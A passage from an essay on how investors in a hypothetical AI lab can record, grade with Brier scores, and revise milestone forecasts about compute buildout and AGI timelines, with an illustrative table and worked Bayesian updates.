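The backers should write the forecast down before the money is spent, in a form that somebody else can check later. Wording can easily make a forecast hard to grade. The State of AI Report, for example, graded its ten predictions from the previous year and counted two as correct, three as wrong and five as partly correct, as Lee reports. It sensibly counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if every condition comes true. Grading "AGI 2027" will first require a definition of AGI.

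Each entry needs an event, a date, a probability and a named judge. Since AGI can arrive only once, most of the entries should be about earlier steps. Redwood Research makes the same criticism of Anthropic, which gave a date for powerful AI but no predictions for the time before it. The invented lab's record might begin like this, with illustrative chances:

| Event | Due | Chance |
|---|---|---|
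| Main cluster runs at full size | 1 July 2027 | 50% |
| First large test reaches 25% utilisation | 1 September 2027 | 60% |
| Main pre-training run has started | 1 October 2027 | 50% |
| METR or a similar body confirms a Superhuman AI Researcher at any lab | 31 December 2027 | 33% |
| First general model is on sale | 1 April 2028 | 50% |
| That model is no more than eight months behind on the ECI | on release | 30% |

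AI can now help to fill in such a table. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters match or beat the best people on ordinary questions that would take a team of human experts weeks and cost thousands of dollars. They did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Backers therefore shouldn't yet rely on an AI forecaster to answer "Will this lab be competitive by mid-2029 if it gets its money in January?", which is a conditional question.

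### Scoring and revising it

The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The 33% forecast in the table would score 0.45 if the event happened and 0.11 if it didn't. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way. One score means very little, but a dozen can show whether the lab's planners are consistently too hopeful.

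When the lab falls behind schedule, the backers can revise the remaining dates with a method the AI Futures Project uses to grade *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025. The group compares events with the scenario, estimates how fast the world is moving relative to it (about 70% to 90% as fast, by its August estimate), and stretches or shortens the rest of the timeline to match. Suppose the invented lab takes eight months to reach the stage planned for month six. It is working at 75% of the planned speed, so at that pace the remaining nine months of the schedule will take twelve, and the first model will arrive in month 20 instead of month 15.

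News about AGI calls for a different calculation. Suppose again that the early and late cases are equally likely, and that a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 has a 60% chance in the early case and 5% in the late one. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

- If it arrives, the chance of the early case rises from 50% to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05) = 92%. By the simple sum, the lab's overall chance falls from 26% to 17%.
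- If it doesn't, the chance of the early case falls to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.95) = 30%, and the lab's overall chance rises to 31%.

Backers who settle these numbers in advance are less likely to overreact to a dramatic headline or ignore a dull but important report. After METR's investigation, Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi thinks many people who made such large changes should have made them months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster pace. If the backers revised their numbers every quarter and recorded a reason for each change, they could see whether they had also updated too late.

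A revised forecast can be less certain than the old one. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that forecasters usually become more confident about the date when AGI seems to be getting closer, but may become less confident when it seems to be moving away, because the remaining probability then spreads over many more years, in which compute and research staff will probably grow more slowly. A delay in AGI would improve the invented lab's odds of being in time but make it harder to estimate how much money the lab needs to last until then.
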